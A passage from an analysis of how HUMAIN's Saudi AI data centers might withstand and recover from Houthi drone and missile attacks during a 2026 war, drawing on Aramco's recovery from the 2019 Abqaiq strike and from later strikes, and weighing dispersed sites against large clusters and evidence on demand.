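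Air defense is mainly the state's job, and Saudi forces have a lot of experience with it. On 8 November they intercepted a Houthi ballistic missile aimed at the Eastern Province, according to Arab News' *Aramco building in Riyadh targeted, Saudi energy ministry says* (2026). Successful interceptions can still cause harm, as the headline of Arab News' *Several injured in Riyadh from Houthi missiles interceptions, Saudi Aramco building targeted* (2026) shows.

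Even a very good defense lets something through if the attacks continue. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten gets through. At 99%, the chance is still about 10%. Interceptors are also limited, and airports, oil plants and cities need them too. This is a good reason to also spend money on limiting damage and speeding up repairs.

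### The 2019 attack on Abqaiq and Khurais

The lessons Amin mentioned come from 14 September 2019, when drones and missiles hit Aramco's plant at Abqaiq, which prepares crude oil for export, and the oil field and plant at Khurais. The attack cut Saudi production by 5.7 million barrels a day, more than half the country's output and about 5% of world supply, according to *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities* (Greenley, Ratner and Blanchard, 2019). The Houthis claimed responsibility, but the US and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it.

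ThePrint reports that the strikes punched holes in the towers and tanks that remove water, gas and impurities from crude, and that the fires took hours to put out. Three days later, Aramco officials were privately warning of a disruption lasting "weeks and months", according to Blas and Lee (2019). Publicly, however, the company said Khurais had started producing again within 24 hours and Abqaiq would be back to normal by the end of September. An analyst quoted in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, told readers not to "get too excited".

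The public forecast was correct. Aramco restored total output to 10 million barrels a day in ten days, according to S&P Global. If output recovered at an even pace, the total loss was about 28 million barrels, or roughly three days of normal production. Full repairs took longer. On 12 October, officials said both sites were working at close to full capacity (Fortune (2019)), but some damage remained.

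Aramco recovered this quickly in part because it supplied customers from its stocks and pumped more from other fields while its crews worked around the clock. Khurais could also reach full capacity before Aramco had repaired everything, even though some of its 90-meter processing towers had burnt out, as BNN Bloomberg reported. The plant therefore presumably had spare equipment.

Aramco then prepared for several attacks at once. Its chief executive, Amin Nasser, described the changes in an October 2026 interview in Gulf Times' *How Aramco learned to keep pumping oil under fire* (2026). The company set up rapid-response teams, which it calls "zero-hour responders", and enlarged its emergency stocks. Drones now inspect the damage while a fire is still burning, so crews know what to bring. Aramco gets about 90% of its repair materials from Saudi manufacturers or a local warehouse. Nasser said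 the company responds more than six times faster than the industry average, but did not explain how it measured this.

The current war has tested the system. In September 2026 drones burnt down a pumping station on Aramco's largest pipeline. Bulldozers were working on a replacement pipeline the next day, and pumping resumed within days. Al Bawaba's *Saudi Arabia restores full oil capacity after drone strikes* cites an undated official statement, apparently about earlier strikes in the same war, that the main pipeline, the Manifa field and several refineries had recovered while work at Khurais continued.

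Nearly everything Nasser described makes repairs faster, but none of it prevents a strike. In October, the Houthis badly damaged Aramco's headquarters complex. A year after the 2019 attack, the energy consultant Bob McNally told S&P Global that Abqaiq was "still vulnerable", although he assumed Aramco had improved its defenses. If HUMAIN is following Aramco, its most important preparations should be crews, spare parts and practiced repairs, but Amin mentioned none of these.

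### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

HUMAIN can't stockpile computing time before an attack and sell it afterwards, as an oil producer can with oil, because any time a GPU stands idle is lost for good. Customers can postpone some jobs, such as processing a large archive of documents, but a chatbot's users expect an immediate answer.

Inference can move to another site that has a copy of the finished model and free chips, much as Aramco increased production at other fields. Sending a request from Riyadh to Oxagon and back adds a little over 10 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice. But HUMAIN aims to sell all its capacity in advance, which lenders like. If it does, no other site will have chips free to take over the work.

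Saving the progress of a long training run is easier than replacing the machines needed to continue it. If the machines fail, training restarts from the last saved copy of the model, so hourly copies limit the loss to about an hour of work. For a model with a trillion parameters, each copy takes up about 14 terabytes and takes around 20 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The developer must store the copy at another site, or a fire could destroy it along with the machines. To continue training, the developer also needs a new cluster. If 20 days of training remain on 32,000 GPUs and only 16,000 are available, the rest will take about 40 days.

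Replacing destroyed chips could take months. Aramco can get most of its repair materials in Saudi Arabia, but HUMAIN's chips come from American suppliers and need export licenses. EconoTimes reports that the systems in HUMAIN's October plan will arrive from late 2026 into 2027. This schedule is for a new project, so it is only a rough guide to how long an emergency order would take. It is unclear whether replacements would count towards the 35,000 chips that the US government has authorized.

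Aramco also has a financial advantage over HUMAIN, because attacks that reduce the supply of Gulf oil raise the price of every remaining barrel. Aramco sold oil for an average of $95.20 a barrel in the third quarter of 2026, up from $70.10 a year earlier, according to Naharnet's *Higher oil prices boost Saudi Aramco profits despite disruption from attacks* (2026). Its net profit rose 35%, or 9% excluding the sale of a stake in a Malaysian refinery. HUMAIN is far too small to affect the world price of compute if one of its sites is damaged, and its customers might demand a lower price to stay.

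The comparison with oil is therefore useful for planning repairs, but customers would wait longer for their service to return than it suggests. Amazon's damaged Gulf sites, still disrupted after six months, are probably a better guide to how long a badly hit data center takes to recover.

### Small sites or large clusters

Dispersal becomes cheaper as the number of sites grows, at least in theory. Suppose HUMAIN promises customers 300 MW and wants to still deliver it after losing any one site. With two sites, each needs 300 MW of capacity, so half of the equipment is spare. With seven 50 MW sites, only one-seventh is spare. The table uses the same $21.7 million per megawatt and HUMAIN's ratio of 320 GPUs per megawatt.

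| Sites of equal size | Size of each | Cost of spare capacity | GPUs in the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 MW | None, but no protection | 96,000 |
| 2 | 300 MW | $6.5 billion | 96,000 |
| 3 | 150 MW | $3.3 billion | 48,000 |
| 4 | 100 MW | $2.2 billion | 32,000 |
| 7 | 50 MW | $1.1 billion | 16,000 |

The last column shows the drawback of dispersal for training very large models. GPUs constantly exchange results during training, which is much slower over long-distance links than over the cables inside a building. If two sites each train a copy of a trillion-parameter model, they may need to exchange about 2 terabytes after every step. That takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit link, while the step itself might take ten. Developers can use faster links or exchange results less often, and some already train across several sites. But this makes the work more complicated, and customers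 can usually rent one large cluster somewhere else.

The table also leaves out some costs of small sites. Each needs its own grid connection, guards, technicians and backup systems. Spreading capacity across more sites also creates more places to defend and raises the chance that an attacker hits at least one, though each loss is smaller.

HUMAIN plans to do both inference and training. The law firm Covington (2025) describes 200 MW of Qualcomm systems for inference, which HUMAIN could divide among several cities fairly easily. The project with xAI would be harder to disperse. Blackridge Research's *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia* describes a network of data centers around a flagship of more than 500 MW, intended partly for training frontier models. HUMAIN's own needs are smaller, since the GPUs that trained ALLaM would draw only roughly 13 MW.

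A sensible compromise would be to run inference at many smaller sites and accept one or two large clusters for training, frequently backing up the unfinished models elsewhere. HUMAIN may be planning something like this, but about four-fifths of its capacity with a known location is on one campus, so it would have to spread inference much more widely than its current projects do.

### Has demand really not slowed?

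Amin said HUMAIN had seen no slowdown in demand from AI companies despite the war. Hancock reported that HUMAIN also told Bloomberg its construction timeline was on track. The company has not published how many customers it was negotiating with before and after the first strikes, so outsiders can only look at its announcements.

Some signs are encouraging. The unnamed US customer's plan, reported by The National, and the preliminary agreement with Nebius both date from October. HUMAIN was also still preparing to build. Three days after the strike on Aramco's headquarters, MEED reported HUMAIN's tender for 100 MW at Al Sa'ad, with an option to double it. These companies presumably knew about the attacks on Amazon and went ahead despite them.

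But large contracts take months to negotiate, so the October announcements may reflect decisions made in the summer. Companies that lost interest would have had no reason to announce it. If HUMAIN cut its prices after the war began, by 30% for example, demand could have stayed steady despite a real loss of interest, but there is no public evidence that it did so.

Lenders have stayed as well. The clearest recent example is Infra, which signed its loans in November, after the October attacks on Riyadh. This is weak evidence because Infra is a state lender, with a strong reason to keep HUMAIN building during the war. A similar loan from a foreign bank, without a state guarantee, would be much better evidence.

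Amin's statement could have been true when he made it on 3 September but false by mid-October. Early in the war, the UAE and Qatar were hit hardest and Saudi Arabia suffered fewer attacks, according to Azhari, Maccioni and colleagues (2026), in *Saudi Arabia postpones its 'Davos in the Desert' conference after attacks*. Some customers may even have preferred Saudi Arabia for that reason. But by 19 October the Houthis had struck military, energy and civilian sites across the country, including Riyadh's international airport, and had killed at least 18 people.

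The conference in that article is the Future Investment Initiative, an annual event in Riyadh where the Saudi state presents its projects to foreign financiers. It was due to open on 26 October 2026, but the organizers postponed it a week beforehand. It is now scheduled for 25 to 28 October 2027.

The FII Institute didn't publicly blame the attacks for the postponement of its conference. Its October statement, as reported in Al Eqtisadiah's *مؤسسة مبادرة مستقبل الاستثمار "تؤجل" مؤتمرها العاشر إلى عام 2027* (2026), refers to the scale of participation and the quality and impact of the event. Its chief executive gave a similar reason in November. Xinhua's *FII Institute reschedules 10th Future Investment Initiative to Oct. 2027* (2026) cites regional tensions, while *Saudi Arabia sets October 2027 date for next iteration of flagship FII* (Essaid, 2026) connects the decision to the Houthi attacks,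 as Azhari and colleagues did. Security was almost certainly the main reason, but the two explanations are compatible, since many foreign guests would probably have stayed away from a city under missile attack.

The conference's postponement is only indirect evidence about demand for compute, because a banker who refuses to fly to Riyadh can still lend to a project there, and a company can rent GPUs without sending anyone. But HUMAIN relies on such conferences. It announced several of its largest agreements at the 2025 conference, and the draft program for 2026 included the head of Goldman Sachs, which is reportedly arranging financing for its data centers. The next conference is a year away. Before then, HUMAIN has to persuade customers to sign leases that may last ten years.
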